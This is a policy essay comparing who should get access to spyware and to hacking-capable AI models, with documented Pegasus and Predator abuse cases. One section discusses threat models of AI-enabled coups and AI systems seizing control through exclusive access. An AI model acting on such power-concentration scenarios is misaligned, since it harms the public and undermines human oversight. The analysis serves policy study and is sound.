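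Organisations that score high on both measures are "keystone defenders". Examples include Apple, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and government bodies that protect networks. Many power and water companies are critical but immature. Society can function without any one independent security researcher or university, but they adopt new tools quickly and find flaws that affect everyone. The strategy calls them "force multipliers". It puts the two critical groups first and force multipliers second.

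Under managed access, these ratings could become tiers. In the strategy's example, keystone defenders get the full model with minimal safeguards, and can even use it to automate operations that would look plainly malicious from anyone else. Smaller security vendors, start-ups and researchers can use it to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan an attack campaign against a particular target. Everyone else remains subject to the ordinary safeguards.

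The plan gives a lot of attention to defenders with little money. Schools, water utilities and healthcare providers are frequent targets and often can't afford even basic protection, so a scheme that admits only strong applicants could widen the gap between rich and poor organisations. Access to a model may not help much on its own. Many energy companies run decades-old control systems that are cut off from outside networks, lack staff who understand AI and face heavy paperwork for any change. The plan therefore favours reaching such organisations through the firms that already supply their equipment or manage their security. It also suggests lower prices, free training and public test sites where suppliers can try out new tools.

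Organisations with weak security may not need the most dangerous AI skills. The plan reviews five sets of attacks on critical infrastructure, including those on Ukraine's power grid and Israeli water systems. Poor settings were the main problem in all five, although two also involved software flaws. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, exploited remote access that lacked a second login check. A model can help find such mistakes without being able to write an exploit, so a developer can help a small utility at fairly low risk.

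When a model is too dangerous to share, the strategy proposes that its owner, whether a company or a government, use it to run simulated attacks on important organisations and tell them the results. These keystone defenders could then fix their weaknesses without access to the model.

### Newer proposals and what they assume

Proposals from 2026 keep much of this structure. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a closed model reduces misuse but also makes its defensive benefits narrow, hard for others to reproduce and dependent on a vendor's private decisions. A fully open model helps defenders faster but makes attacks easier to attempt. The paper therefore favours monitored access for verified defenders, and treats OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as an example.

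OpenAI defends its programme in similar terms. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* lists "democratized access" as the first of three principles behind the programme. OpenAI has also written that safeguards should increase with capability and that the programme should reflect the full range of people who do defensive work.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) extends the idea beyond cybersecurity. Access to the most capable systems, used in fields such as defence, aviation and finance, would depend on legitimate need, the organisation's responsibility, its technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. The provider would keep control through hosted access or a formal agreement, log use and be able to withdraw permission. The proposal also sets a ceiling above which nobody, including companies and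 defence ministries, should build or deploy a system under any access rule.

The case for purpose and conduct needs these claims to be true:

- Providers can verify thousands of applicants, and impostors mostly fail.
- Monitoring can tell defence from attack, even when the requests look alike.
- Customers will accept that monitoring, although their requests may expose their own weaknesses or their clients' secrets.
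- Defenders who get a model fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them.
- Other developers impose similar controls. As Shah and colleagues warn, if only one does, an attacker can switch to a less secure system.

### Where the two views part

There is less disagreement about who should be sold spyware than about who should be sold AI, because private buyers have so little lawful use for spyware. Even someone who judges customers by purpose would refuse to sell spyware to a hospital, and might sell it to a police force only for authorised investigations and with a way to check what the police did. But both have good reasons to want an AI model that finds software flaws.

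On the first view, being a government agency is itself a reason for trust, because state agencies have legal powers and public oversight. On the purpose-based view, the reason for trust is the work an agency does. Differential access classes the NSA, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as keystone defenders because they all protect important networks. However, the plan rates whole organisations, so a developer following it would still have to check whether an application came from the NSA's defenders or its spies.

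Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had Mythos Preview, while CISA did not. CISA is the civilian agency that helps hospitals and utilities defend themselves, so a ranking by defensive value would have put it near the top. The testing institute's access fits both views more easily. OpenAI gave that institute and its British counterpart, both government bodies, GPT-5.4-Cyber for the specific task of evaluating the model's hacking skills and safeguards.

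Whether a hospital should rank below a police force also depends on whether access should be based on status or defensive value. If it is based on status, the police come first, and the hospital must wait for an official to approve it. American policy is milder, since the June order names rural hospitals among those that agencies should help to get security tools. If access is based on defensive value, the hospital has the stronger claim to a model that finds flaws, although under differential access its security supplier might use the model on its behalf. A police force would have to show that it needed the model to protect something or to carry out a lawful investigation.

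Maintainers of free software are harder to classify. Thousands of companies may build a volunteer's code into their products, which makes the code critical even if the volunteer works alone and has no security staff. The Log4j flaw and the XZ Utils backdoor showed how much can depend on such code. Under a rule based on government status, a maintainer has no claim to access without official approval. Differential access includes independent researchers, some of whom work on free software, but they would probably lose access first if a model's abilities jumped, because they are numerous and hard to supervise. At the highest levels of danger, then, even a system based on purpose admits only a few large organisations, and perhaps a government that runs tests for everyone else. Some of the organisations tested might worry that an intelligence agency would keep the flaws it found for its own use.

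It also matters which government approves the customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that another state's export decision can cut a country's defenders off from the best models while its adversaries use similar ones to attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre holds that defenders must adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do. A hospital in Leeds could meet every test of purpose and conduct and still lose access because of a US government decision. From the first point of view that may be acceptable, since American officials answer to American voters, but someone who ranks customers by defensive value would have to justify giving patients in Leeds less weight.

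## The arguments against trusting governments or restricting access

Two other groups reject much of the case for restricted access. Critics of the spyware trade think governments are the customers most able to do grave harm, and many of them want a complete ban. Supporters of broad access to AI think powerful models protect more people when nearly everyone can use them, and they object to officials deciding who gets access first.

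### Governments as the most dangerous customers

The critics' argument is mainly about what a customer can do with stolen information:

1. Spyware does the most harm when its user can also use force against the target.
2. Governments can arrest, prosecute, imprison and deport people. A private intruder can blackmail or rob them, but has none of those powers.
3. Governments can keep their use of a tool secret, so most targets never learn of it.
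4. They also control many of the police and prosecutors who would investigate an abuse.
5. Vetting a government before a sale leaves all these powers in place.
6. A government-only rule therefore reserves the tool for the customers who could do the worst with it.

Just Security's *Spyware Out of the Shadows* describes how repressive governments can use spyware to identify dissidents and track them through their phones. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that examines phones for spyware, has found it on the devices of activists and journalists who suffered torture, unlawful arrest or physical violence. That doesn't prove that the spyware led to the abuse, since such governments arrested dissidents long before smartphones. But spyware makes dissidents easier to find, and companies have sold it to states that could not have built it themselves. EDRi's *Spyware and state abuse* (2025),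 a position paper from a network of European digital rights groups, cites a British intelligence estimate that more than 80 countries have bought spyware.

This argument concerns how badly governments can hurt people, but private abusers may well have more victims. NSO told the European Parliament that its customers use Pegasus against more than 12,000 people a year. EDRi also describes "stalkerware", cheap apps that people secretly install to monitor a partner or an employee. Data breaches at three stalkerware makers exposed more than 100,000 monitored devices. Keeping spyware from private buyers would therefore prevent real harm, even if governments are the most dangerous customers.

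Secrecy makes government abuse hard to correct. Paganini (2026), in *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite*, writes that European victims face years of legal battles and get few answers because governments shield surveillance behind national security. Investigators can become targets too. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement* (2026), issued with dozens of other groups and experts, concerns Stelios Kouloglou, whose phone a Pegasus customer infected in 2022 and 2023, while he was a substitute member of the European Parliament committee investigating Pegasus. The Citizen Lab did not attribute the attack to a particular government, and it is unclear whether the attack affected the inquiry. In Serbia, a prosecutor who had investigated official corruption received an Apple warning of a kind that strongly indicates spyware, according to The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026).

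Critics disagree about whether to distrust all governments or only those that the law fails to restrain. Kaye (2024), a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, told US senators that the potential for abuse was obvious when client governments were not bound by human rights law or by constitutional limits on searches. On that view, a vendor could in principle sell safely to governments that respect such limits. Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (2026) finds that democratic and authoritarian governments alike use surveillance technology in ways that erode human rights, and that some tools are too intrusive for anyone to use. Its spyware examples come from Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Egypt, Poland, Greece and the US immigration enforcement agency. If that is right, refusing to sell to dictatorships would not be enough to prevent abuse.

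### From a moratorium to a ban

In 2019, while still special rapporteur, Kaye called for an immediate moratorium on the trade. Global Issues' *Spyware* (2021) reports that a group of UN experts repeated the call in August 2021, after journalists and Amnesty exposed widespread surveillance with Pegasus, and complained that governments had ignored the first one. A moratorium is temporary, so its supporters can accept that sales might resume under better rules.

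Others want a permanent ban but disagree about what it should cover. ARTICLE 19's *EU civil society demands action against spyware threats* calls for a ban on spyware that grossly violates fundamental rights and for which no safeguards would be sufficient. That wording leaves open whether a more limited tool could be lawful. EDRi wants the EU to ban the development, production, sale, export and use of all spyware, by states as well as private buyers.

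EDRi argues against spyware by comparing it with older methods. A hidden microphone usually stays in one room, and a house search ends when the officers leave. Spyware goes wherever the phone goes and can record anyone nearby. European human rights law permits targeted surveillance only under clear laws, with independent oversight and strict tests of necessity and proportionality. EDRi concludes that spyware's design prevents it from meeting these requirements.

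Some human rights experts have suggested features that might make spyware acceptable, such as extracting only specified data, flagging apparent misuse, a kill switch and a permanent log of what operators do. EDRi replies that no such technology exists and that neither vendors nor states have a reason to build it. That goes too far, because NSO says Pegasus already has a kill switch and a log. But no outsider has the right to read that log without the customer's permission. A law could grant that right, so this part of EDRi's argument supports strict regulation at least as well as a ban.

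Another of its arguments applies even when the police follow every rule. Spyware works only while the flaws it exploits remain unfixed, so governments that buy it are paying to keep those flaws secret, which leaves other people's phones exposed. EDRi cites Google's finding that spyware vendors had exploited 20 of the 25 zero-day flaws its threat analysts identified in 2023. Vetting customers doesn't address this harm, because even a careful police force needs the flaws to stay unfixed.

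The serious argument against a ban is NSO's "going dark" argument that if kidnappers plan by encrypted message, police may have no way to read the messages without spyware. A ban might also increase pressure for encryption "backdoors", deliberate weaknesses that would expose every user so that police could avoid hacking a few. EDRi rejects both spyware and backdoors, arguing that a free society must accept that some communications stay out of the state's reach. This position is consistent, but some investigations would fail as a result, and EDRi doesn't estimate how many. EDRi also accepts that spyware firms would leave the EU after a ban.

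Most governments in this debate want to keep spyware and regulate it. Twenty-five countries have adopted the Pall Mall Process's code of practice. ECPMF's *Civil society open letter in response to recent spyware abuse cases* points out that the code is non-binding and targets "irresponsible" use, which implies that some use is responsible. Freedom House, in *How Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse*, considers the code a step in the right direction, especially its provision for keeping irresponsible vendors out of government contracts. Amirfar (2026), in *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, wants states to work towards binding, enforceable rules.

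The kidnapping example is a good argument for letting police hack a phone under a warrant, with a court able to check what they did. It is a much weaker argument for a government-only sales rule, because the warrant makes the search acceptable, and many state agencies operate without one.

### Exclusive AI access and the people a ruler needs

A related argument is that a group with sole access to the best AI models could use them to seize or keep power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, developed it in *AI-enabled coups*. Even dictators currently have to rely on other people, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can stall or leak. If AI systems could do these people's jobs, a ruler could govern without their consent. Traditional coups need many conspirators, but according to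 *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a small group with highly advanced AI could carry one out.

The same check applies to spyware on a smaller scale. An agency that uses Pegasus needs staff to choose targets and read the data it collects, and one of them may object or talk to a reporter, as a former Moroccan intelligence officer eventually did. An AI system that sorted the messages would do some of this work, leaving fewer people who could object or talk, and it could search far more phones than a team of analysts.

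Exclusive access also makes this worse because the courts, legislators and rival agencies that might resist would not have comparable systems. That is a reason to worry about reserving the strongest AI for governments, especially for one branch of one government.

Companies can concentrate power as well. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's hacking model reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a country's systems at a decisive moment. The post calls Project Glasswing sensible because it gives the owners of important systems time to repair them. But it objects that a private company is deciding whose systems deserve protection, without agreed criteria or democratic accountability. Coup plotters would have strong reasons to pressure or infiltrate such a company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* extends the concern to models that companies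 keep for their own use, which might match a state's intelligence and hacking abilities without being subject to the same democratic checks.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated access is not enough to show that catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one also has to explain how influence turns into harm and why the available means of correction fail. The paper adds that wide access isn't automatically safe either, because small groups outside government could use a widely available hacking model to cause the same kind of disruption.

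People also disagree about whether human coups add to the danger that AI systems themselves take control, or partly replace it. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that they mostly add to it, because people attempting a coup would have to trust AI systems with a great deal of power when they could not easily use other people to supervise those systems.

The 2026 restrictions did not create the exclusive access this argument requires. Glasswing's members included competitors of Anthropic, and the public had comparable models within months. The danger would be greater if access stayed limited to a short list for years, or if outsiders did not know a powerful model existed.

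### The case for broad access

Supporters of broad access start from the number of people who have something to defend:

1. Powerful models help people find and fix flaws, and most of the people who could do so will never be on a list.
2. While they wait for access, their systems stay vulnerable.
3. Early access gives large, well-connected companies an advantage over smaller competitors.
4. Officials who choose the customers can reward friends and punish critics.
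5. Attackers soon get similar capabilities elsewhere.
6. Developers should therefore test a model, add safeguards and release it to everyone as soon as they can.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted part of the government's position when the company limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners in June. According to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, he wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling to as many people as possible, and it picks customers itself for its most permissive cyber models. His distinction is still useful, because a government can test a model for dangerous capabilities without deciding who gets to use it.

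Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the June executive order prepared the way for licensing. He called it a mistake, though not a huge one. He argued that if the thresholds are classified, most researchers at AI companies cannot know whether the order covers the model they are training, because they lack security clearances. He also asked what intelligence agencies would do in 30 days to make a model safer. Ball does support a federal law on frontier models.

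Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, noticed that the order set no firm deadline for officials to comment on the choice of partners, which could let them favor some companies over others. But he thought the order might still be better than the earlier informal arrangements, which already allowed arbitrary decisions. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, welcomed the order but wanted civilian officials to run any system of differential access. He worried that customers in Europe and elsewhere would distrust an American model if a spy agency had examined it first.

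The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples of favouritism. An administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release. The group offers no evidence that any of this has happened, though a secret partner list would make such favouritism hard to detect.

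One can object to secret official lists and still support restrictions under a published law. The Center accepts that the government's action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants Congress to define that power, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

Secrecy may also favour established AI developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its August preview of the framework. Companies that have seen the framework can plan their releases around it, while others have to guess. Developers of open models may be at less of a disadvantage than other small firms, since the framework reportedly exempts them. More than 25 organisations from the left and right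 asked the administration to publish the framework.

Some developers would go further than OpenAI and let anyone download their models' weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued for this in 2024, when his company, Meta, released a new version of its Llama models. He expected foreign spies to steal closed models anyway, so he thought keeping models closed would mostly deny them to start-ups, universities and small businesses. If everyone had similar models, he thought, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold back criminals. But in 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about which models it opened.

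### What a broad release cannot take back

Opponents of broad release reply that it is hard to reverse, because a developer cannot recall published weights even if someone later discovers a dangerous use for them. The developer can, however, quickly lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. When nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, that difference is a good reason to start with a small group of users.

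The objection is weaker for hosted access, which a provider can withdraw, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But users keep any exploits they have already obtained, so even a hosted release is only partly reversible.

Delaying wider access can also do permanent damage. If criminals break into a hospital through a flaw that its staff would have found with a better model, nobody can restore the patients' privacy. Whether a delay reduces harm therefore depends on how each side uses it. A few weeks of restricted access do a lot of good if the chosen partners repair software that everyone uses, but very little if they mainly protect themselves or wait.

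Restricting access can be useful even though substitutes will eventually make it ineffective, provided defenders finish enough of their work first. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that rival companies, and eventually open models, will match Mythos, and supports limited early access for that reason.

### Where the four views disagree

Much of the disagreement comes down to five factual questions, which the supporters of each view tend to answer differently.

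| Question | Restrict to governments and those they approve | Restrict by purpose and conduct | Do not trust governments | Make AI broadly available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often do admitted governments abuse the tool? | Rarely | Often enough to need continuous checks | Often, including in democracies | Often enough that officials should not choose the customers |
| Does licensing screen out the likely abusers? | Mostly | Only if checks continue after approval | No | It mainly gives officials a way to favour allies |
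| Does the capability stay with the chosen customers? | Long enough to justify the limits | Long enough for defenders to prepare | No, the trade keeps spreading it | No, substitutes appear quickly |
| Can a vendor detect and stop misuse? | Partly, but courts and legislatures matter more | Yes, if it hosts and monitors the product | Not when the customer is a state | Well enough for hosted models; much less so for open weights |
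| What does excluding everyone else cost? | Less than open sale would | A lot, if it leaves out important defenders | Very little for spyware | A great deal, in unfixed flaws and lost competition |

The same person can take different sides on spyware and AI. Someone who would ban Pegasus might support Glasswing, since most of its members are companies defending their own systems. Another person might trust the police with Pegasus but object when the White House decides which companies may use a new model.

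The answers also affect one another. If vendors can reliably stop misuse, it matters less if licensing officials misjudge a government, because the vendor can cut it off later. If vendors can't, the decision to sell is the last real safeguard. And if a capability spreads within weeks, even a well-chosen list of customers prevents little misuse.

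## How often vetted government customers have abused spyware

Governments that passed the vendors' checks have used spyware against journalists, lawyers, opposition politicians and, in one case, a ruler's former wife. Forensic laboratories and courts have confirmed cases in many countries. Nobody outside the agencies that use spyware knows what share of its use is abusive.

Abuse here means using spyware on people because of their politics, their journalism or a private quarrel, even if a local judge signed the order.

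### How investigators identify the spyware and the customer

An investigation usually starts when someone receives an odd text message or a warning from Apple and gives a laboratory a copy of their phone's backup and internal logs. Pegasus is designed to delete its traces, but an iPhone keeps several separate records of which programs ran and how much data they sent. Investigators search these records for program names that they have seen on other infected phones and that no legitimate software uses. Android phones keep fewer such records, so tests on them are more often inconclusive.

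Investigators also link infections to vendors by examining the servers behind them. *The rise and fall of NSO Group* (Travère, 2021) describes how Ahmed Mansoor, an activist in the United Arab Emirates, received a suspicious link by text message in 2016 and forwarded it to Bill Marczak, an analyst at the Citizen Lab. Marczak recognised the web address because he had already traced dozens of similar ones to NSO. The laboratory then opened the link on its own phone and captured the spyware. Because NSO runs the relay servers itself, such a match identifies Pegasus with high confidence. WhatsApp and Apple also have records of attacks on their users, which can confirm a laboratory's result.

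Naming the customer is harder, because nothing on the phone identifies the agency that chose the target. Investigators sort the spyware's servers into groups that each seem to serve one customer, then look for other people targeted through the same group. A group used against a dozen Saudi dissidents in four countries probably serves Saudi Arabia. The Citizen Lab used this approach in 2018 to count 36 Pegasus operators worldwide. The inference is weaker when several governments would want the same information, as with the attack on Stelios Kouloglou, which remains unattributed. The intruders could have reached confidential papers from the European Parliament's spyware inquiry, according to The Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026).

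Forensic tests can miss infections because people replace their phones, old logs disappear, and vendors learn to leave fewer traces, so a negative result doesn't prove that a phone is clean. India's Supreme Court appointed a technical committee to examine 29 phones whose owners suspected Pegasus. According to The Citizen Lab's *Spyware Litigation Tracker*, the committee found some kind of malware on five but could not find Pegasus on any. Tests probably miss far more infections than they wrongly report, so counts of confirmed victims are best read as minimums.

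### The Pegasus Project

The largest body of evidence came out in July 2021. Forbidden Stories, a Paris non-profit, coordinated more than 80 journalists from 17 news organisations, with technical support from Amnesty's Security Lab. The journalists had access to a leaked list of over 50,000 phone numbers that, according to Travère, NSO's customers in at least ten countries had selected for surveillance.

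A number on the list shows at most that a customer was interested in its owner, not that anyone tried to infect the phone or succeeded. The reporters identified the owners of more than 1,000 of the numbers, including at least 180 journalists and 85 human rights defenders, as well as politicians, business people and heads of state. Public figures are the easiest to identify from a phone number, so the unidentified owners may well include a much higher share of ordinary criminal suspects.

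Amnesty's laboratory examined 67 phones whose numbers were on the list. Pegasus had infected 23, and another 14 showed signs of an attempted infection. The tests on the other 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had since bought a new phone. On some phones, the first trace of Pegasus appeared within seconds of the time recorded beside the number on the list, which is strong evidence that the list was connected to Pegasus.

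NSO rejected the findings. It called the figure of 50,000 "exaggerated" and said the list could not be of numbers that governments had targeted with Pegasus. It suggested that the numbers might come from routine lookups, which show whether a phone is switched on and which network it is using, and that customers use lookup systems mostly for purposes other than surveillance. That may be true of many entries. But an operator might well run such a lookup just before an attack, so NSO's explanation is compatible with the forensic results.

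NSO also wrote that nobody had used its technology on the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi or on the relatives named in the reporters' questions. In the same exchange, it said it had no insight into its customers' intelligence activities. Both statements can be true only if NSO relied on what customers told it or on logs they agreed to show it.

The 67 phones are too unrepresentative a sample to estimate how many of the 50,000 people were hacked. They belonged to people whom reporters could find, who had reason to worry and who agreed to a test. Just over half had traces of Pegasus, but it would be unsound to apply that proportion to the whole list and conclude that there were about 27,000 targets.

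### Saudi Arabia and its critics abroad

Saudi Arabia signed a contract with NSO in 2017, worth $55 million according to Israeli press reports. Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada, was then in regular contact with Khashoggi. The Citizen Lab reported in October 2018 that an operator it linked to Saudi Arabia had infected Abdulaziz's phone with Pegasus. Saudi agents killed Khashoggi in Istanbul that month.

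Abdulaziz sued NSO in Israel, and his lawyers argue that the exposure of his work with Khashoggi contributed significantly to the decision to kill Khashoggi. The Pegasus Project later found that NSO customers had selected the numbers of Khashoggi's wife, his son, several friends and the Turkish prosecutor in charge of the murder case. Amnesty's laboratory found that someone had hacked the phone of Khashoggi's fiancée, Hatice Cengiz, a few days after the murder. None of this proves that Pegasus helped the killers, because Cengiz's phone was hacked only after the murder and the selection of a number doesn't show that the phone was infected. The messages between Khashoggi and Abdulaziz are the strongest link, and no court has yet ruled on it.

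Another critic, the Saudi satirist Ghanem Almasarir, got further by suing Saudi Arabia itself. In 2022 Almasarir, who has lived in Britain since 2003, persuaded the High Court in London that state immunity did not block his claim. Saudi Arabia lost its appeal in November 2023 because it had not paid £210,000 that the court had ordered, and it dismissed its lawyers a month later. In January 2026 the High Court awarded Almasarir more than £3 million. Khashoggi's widow, Hanan Elatr, sued NSO in the United States, but the courts there held that they had no jurisdiction over the company.

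There is no public record of any Saudi official being punished for the surveillance. NSO reportedly ended the contract after the harm had been done.

### Mexico, an elected government and a heavy user

Mexico was NSO's first big customer. The attorney general's office signed a contract worth $32 million, and the country's intelligence bureau and army also got access. Mexico had a strong lawful reason to buy the spyware, since it was fighting some of the world's most violent drug gangs. Its agencies then selected more than 15,000 phone numbers in 2016 and 2017 alone, nearly a third of the Pegasus Project list.

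Some of those numbers had no obvious connection to drugs. Operators sent Pegasus links to the journalist Carmen Aristegui, in text messages about her bank balance, and to her 16-year-old son. The list also included people close to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, then an opposition candidate for president: his wife, at least three of his sons, several brothers, his campaign manager, his driver and his cardiologist. It is hard to think of a criminal investigation that would need all these numbers, though there is no proof that agencies infected all the phones.

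Aristegui and other targets gave their messages to the Citizen Lab, which traced them to NSO, and in 2017 her news site published the contract. The federal government announced an investigation that year. The attorney general's office, one of the agencies that had bought Pegasus, was responsible for it. According to the litigation tracker, the investigation appears to have stalled, and US authorities refused to help because they believed it was a sham. Only one prosecution reached trial, and in January 2024 a judge acquitted the defendant, an employee of a private contractor.

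Spyware abuse in Mexico continued after voters replaced the government. López Obrador, who had himself been a likely target, became president in December 2018 and promised that his government would not spy on opponents. Mexican digital rights groups and the Citizen Lab later found Pegasus infections from 2019 to 2021 on the phones of two journalists and a human rights defender, and documents suggested the army was responsible.

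### The ruler of Dubai and Princess Haya

Responsibility is most firmly established in this case, because an English court heard the evidence. In 2019, Princess Haya, a former wife of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid al-Maktoum, took their two children to London, and the couple went to court over them. In the summer of 2020, someone used Pegasus against the phones of Haya, her assistant, two of her security staff and two of her lawyers, one of whom sat in the House of Lords.

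Her lawyers received two separate warnings on the same day that August. Marczak had noticed suspicious activity connected with their firm and sent word of it. Cherie Blair, a lawyer who advised NSO, called to say the company suspected that a customer had misused its product.

Sir Andrew McFarlane, the most senior family judge in England and Wales, ruled on the hacking in May 2021 and published his findings in October. He concluded that agents of the sheikh, Dubai or the United Arab Emirates had carried it out with the sheikh's express or implied authority. He did not accept the suggestion by the sheikh's lawyers that another state, perhaps Jordan, was responsible. He applied the civil standard of proof, which requires only that a fact be more likely than not. The sheikh denied the allegations and objected that he had not seen all the evidence.

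The findings damaged the sheikh's position in the dispute over the children, and Haya later won sole responsibility for major decisions about their lives. London's police closed their own inquiry without charging anyone. NSO ended its contract with the customer.

The customer had promised to use Pegasus only against crime and terrorism. Such a promise offers little protection in a man's personal quarrels when the agency that made it answers to him alone.

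### Greece and Predator

Greece is the only country in this group where people have been convicted, and all of them were involved in supplying the spyware. The spyware was Predator, made by Intellexa, a group founded by the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian. The Citizen Lab first published evidence of Predator in Greece in late 2021, according to its *Intellexa Founder, Three Others Sentenced to 8 Years in Prison* (2026). Its researchers later confirmed that Predator had infected the phones of Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, and Artemis Seaford, a former manager at Meta.

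The scandal began in March 2022, when Koukakis learned of the infection and that the National Intelligence Service (EYP) had also wiretapped him. Four months later, according to Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026), the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis discovered that someone had targeted him with Predator while he was a member of the European Parliament. Both the head of the EYP and a senior aide to the prime minister, his nephew Grigoris Dimitriadis, lost their jobs. An Athens court threw out Dimitriadis's second lawsuit against a reporter who covered the affair (Simits, 2026, *Court rejects former prime ministerial aide’s second SLAPP against Predatorgate journalist*).

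No court has established who the customer was. The government has called the EYP's monitoring of a political opponent's phone a mistake, but denies any political involvement. In 2024 the Supreme Court prosecutor found no evidence linking the EYP or the police to Predator. Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) objects that prosecutors cleared state bodies despite documented evidence of their involvement, including findings by the European Parliament. The EYP and Predator's operator both surveilled Koukakis, which suggests a connection but does not prove one.

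On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian, his former wife and business partner Sara Hamou, the Intellexa executive Felix Bitzios and the businessman Giannis Lavranos. The offences included illegal access to information systems and breaching the secrecy of communications. ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026), from a network of investigative journalists, describes Lavranos as the owner of the Greek security firm that had bought Predator. The court sentenced each defendant to 126 years and eight months, but Greek law caps the time they can serve at eight years because the offences were misdemeanours. It suspended the sentences pending an appeal, to be heard in December.

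The newspaper To Vima reports that the indictment listed 116 alleged targets, which the judge reduced to 87 victims. The judge removed 20 cases in which the operators had sent only test messages, along with a couple of others, and then merged entries that referred to the same person. The convictions covered attempts as well as completed intrusions, so not all 87 victims had an infected phone.

Dilian says he sold only to governments, which were responsible for how they used the technology. *Predator* (2026), in the Greek daily Τα Νέα, quotes his filing in an Israeli court as stating that Predator "was lawfully sold to the Greek state authorities". *Νέες αποκαλύψεις για Predator* (Σκλιάμης, 2026) reports that his side also claims to hold documents from Greek agencies that served as letters of recommendation. Dilian is appealing against a prison sentence and has a strong motive to shift the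 blame, so these claims need checking against the documents themselves. The government-only rule failed whether or not his claims are true, because either Greek agencies used Predator against ministers, journalists and the opposition, or a private company operated a tool that its maker says it sells only to states.

The verdict seemed likely to lead to further action because the court sent the file back to prosecutors to consider espionage charges, but little has come of it. By July the case had been shelved, and a lawyer for the victims had to petition the Supreme Court prosecutor to reopen it (Carassava, 2026, *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission*). In November the same office shelved another complaint alleging espionage (Κοντοπούλου, 2026, *Υποκλοπές*).

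Eight victims are suing Intellexa and 13 individuals for €1 million each, in a case due to be heard in April, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026) reports that Koukakis has taken Greece to the European Court of Human Rights, complaining that the authorities never investigated independently or effectively.

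### What victims in five European countries obtained

Rijtano interviewed five spyware victims for the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia, one each in Greece, Spain, Poland, Hungary and Italy. Of those countries, only Greece had convicted anyone. The victims were chosen because they had a story to tell, but court records largely support their accounts.

In Spain and Hungary, the main obstacle is official secrecy. Victims there could not find out who had spied on them or why. Hungarian prosecutors closed their investigation in June 2022 after finding no unauthorised surveillance. The country's data protection authority also found no violation, for reasons that remain mostly classified. In Spain, a judge shelved even the case of the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, who was himself a victim, in 2023 because Israel would not cooperate. The case reportedly reopened in 2024. Spanish courts have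 been more willing to pursue the vendor, NSO. In 2025 one ordered the indictment of three NSO executives over the hacking of Andreu Van den Eynde, a lawyer for a Catalan separatist party.

In Poland, the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau used Pegasus to monitor Krzysztof Brejza's phone while he was running the opposition's election campaign. He told Rijtano that the surveillance captured 85,000 messages covering ten years, and that state television broadcast altered versions to discredit him. A commission of the Polish Senate concluded in 2023 that the use of spyware against opposition figures had made the 2019 elections unfair. The opposition won power later that year and set up a parliamentary inquiry. Although its leaders had a strong motive to expose what had happened, the criminal cases are still moving slowly.

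An Italian parliamentary committee found that the country's intelligence services had acted lawfully in using spyware from the Israeli firm Paragon to target three activists. The activists dispute this. The finding concerns whether officials followed Italian law, but human rights groups also ask whether the law allowed too much.

In June 2023, the European Parliament recommended that governments notify people after surveillance and give independent bodies access to the data they need. It also called for an EU fund for victims' legal costs and a laboratory that would test phones for free. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the inquiry committee, told Rijtano that "nothing has been done". Of these measures, notification would help most in measuring abuse, because most targets never find out that they were watched.

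### The missing denominator

The rate at which customers abuse spyware cannot be calculated, because neither the number of abusive uses nor the total number of uses is available.

Known victims come mostly from groups that are aware of spyware and can get their phones tested, such as reporters at national newspapers. A provincial trade unionist may never have heard of Amnesty's laboratory, which does this testing. Even well-connected targets can go uncounted. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short*, counts at least 18 EU officials and 10 members of the European Parliament among known targets, and thinks the true total may far exceed 60.

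The same selection effect hides lawful use. Drug traffickers are unlikely to send their phones to Citizen Lab in Toronto to be checked for Pegasus. Police rarely announce that spyware solved a case, because they don't want other suspects to learn how. Outsiders therefore see many abuses and almost no successes, and they would see this whether abuse made up 1% of all use or 50%.

A few counts include people who never asked for a test:

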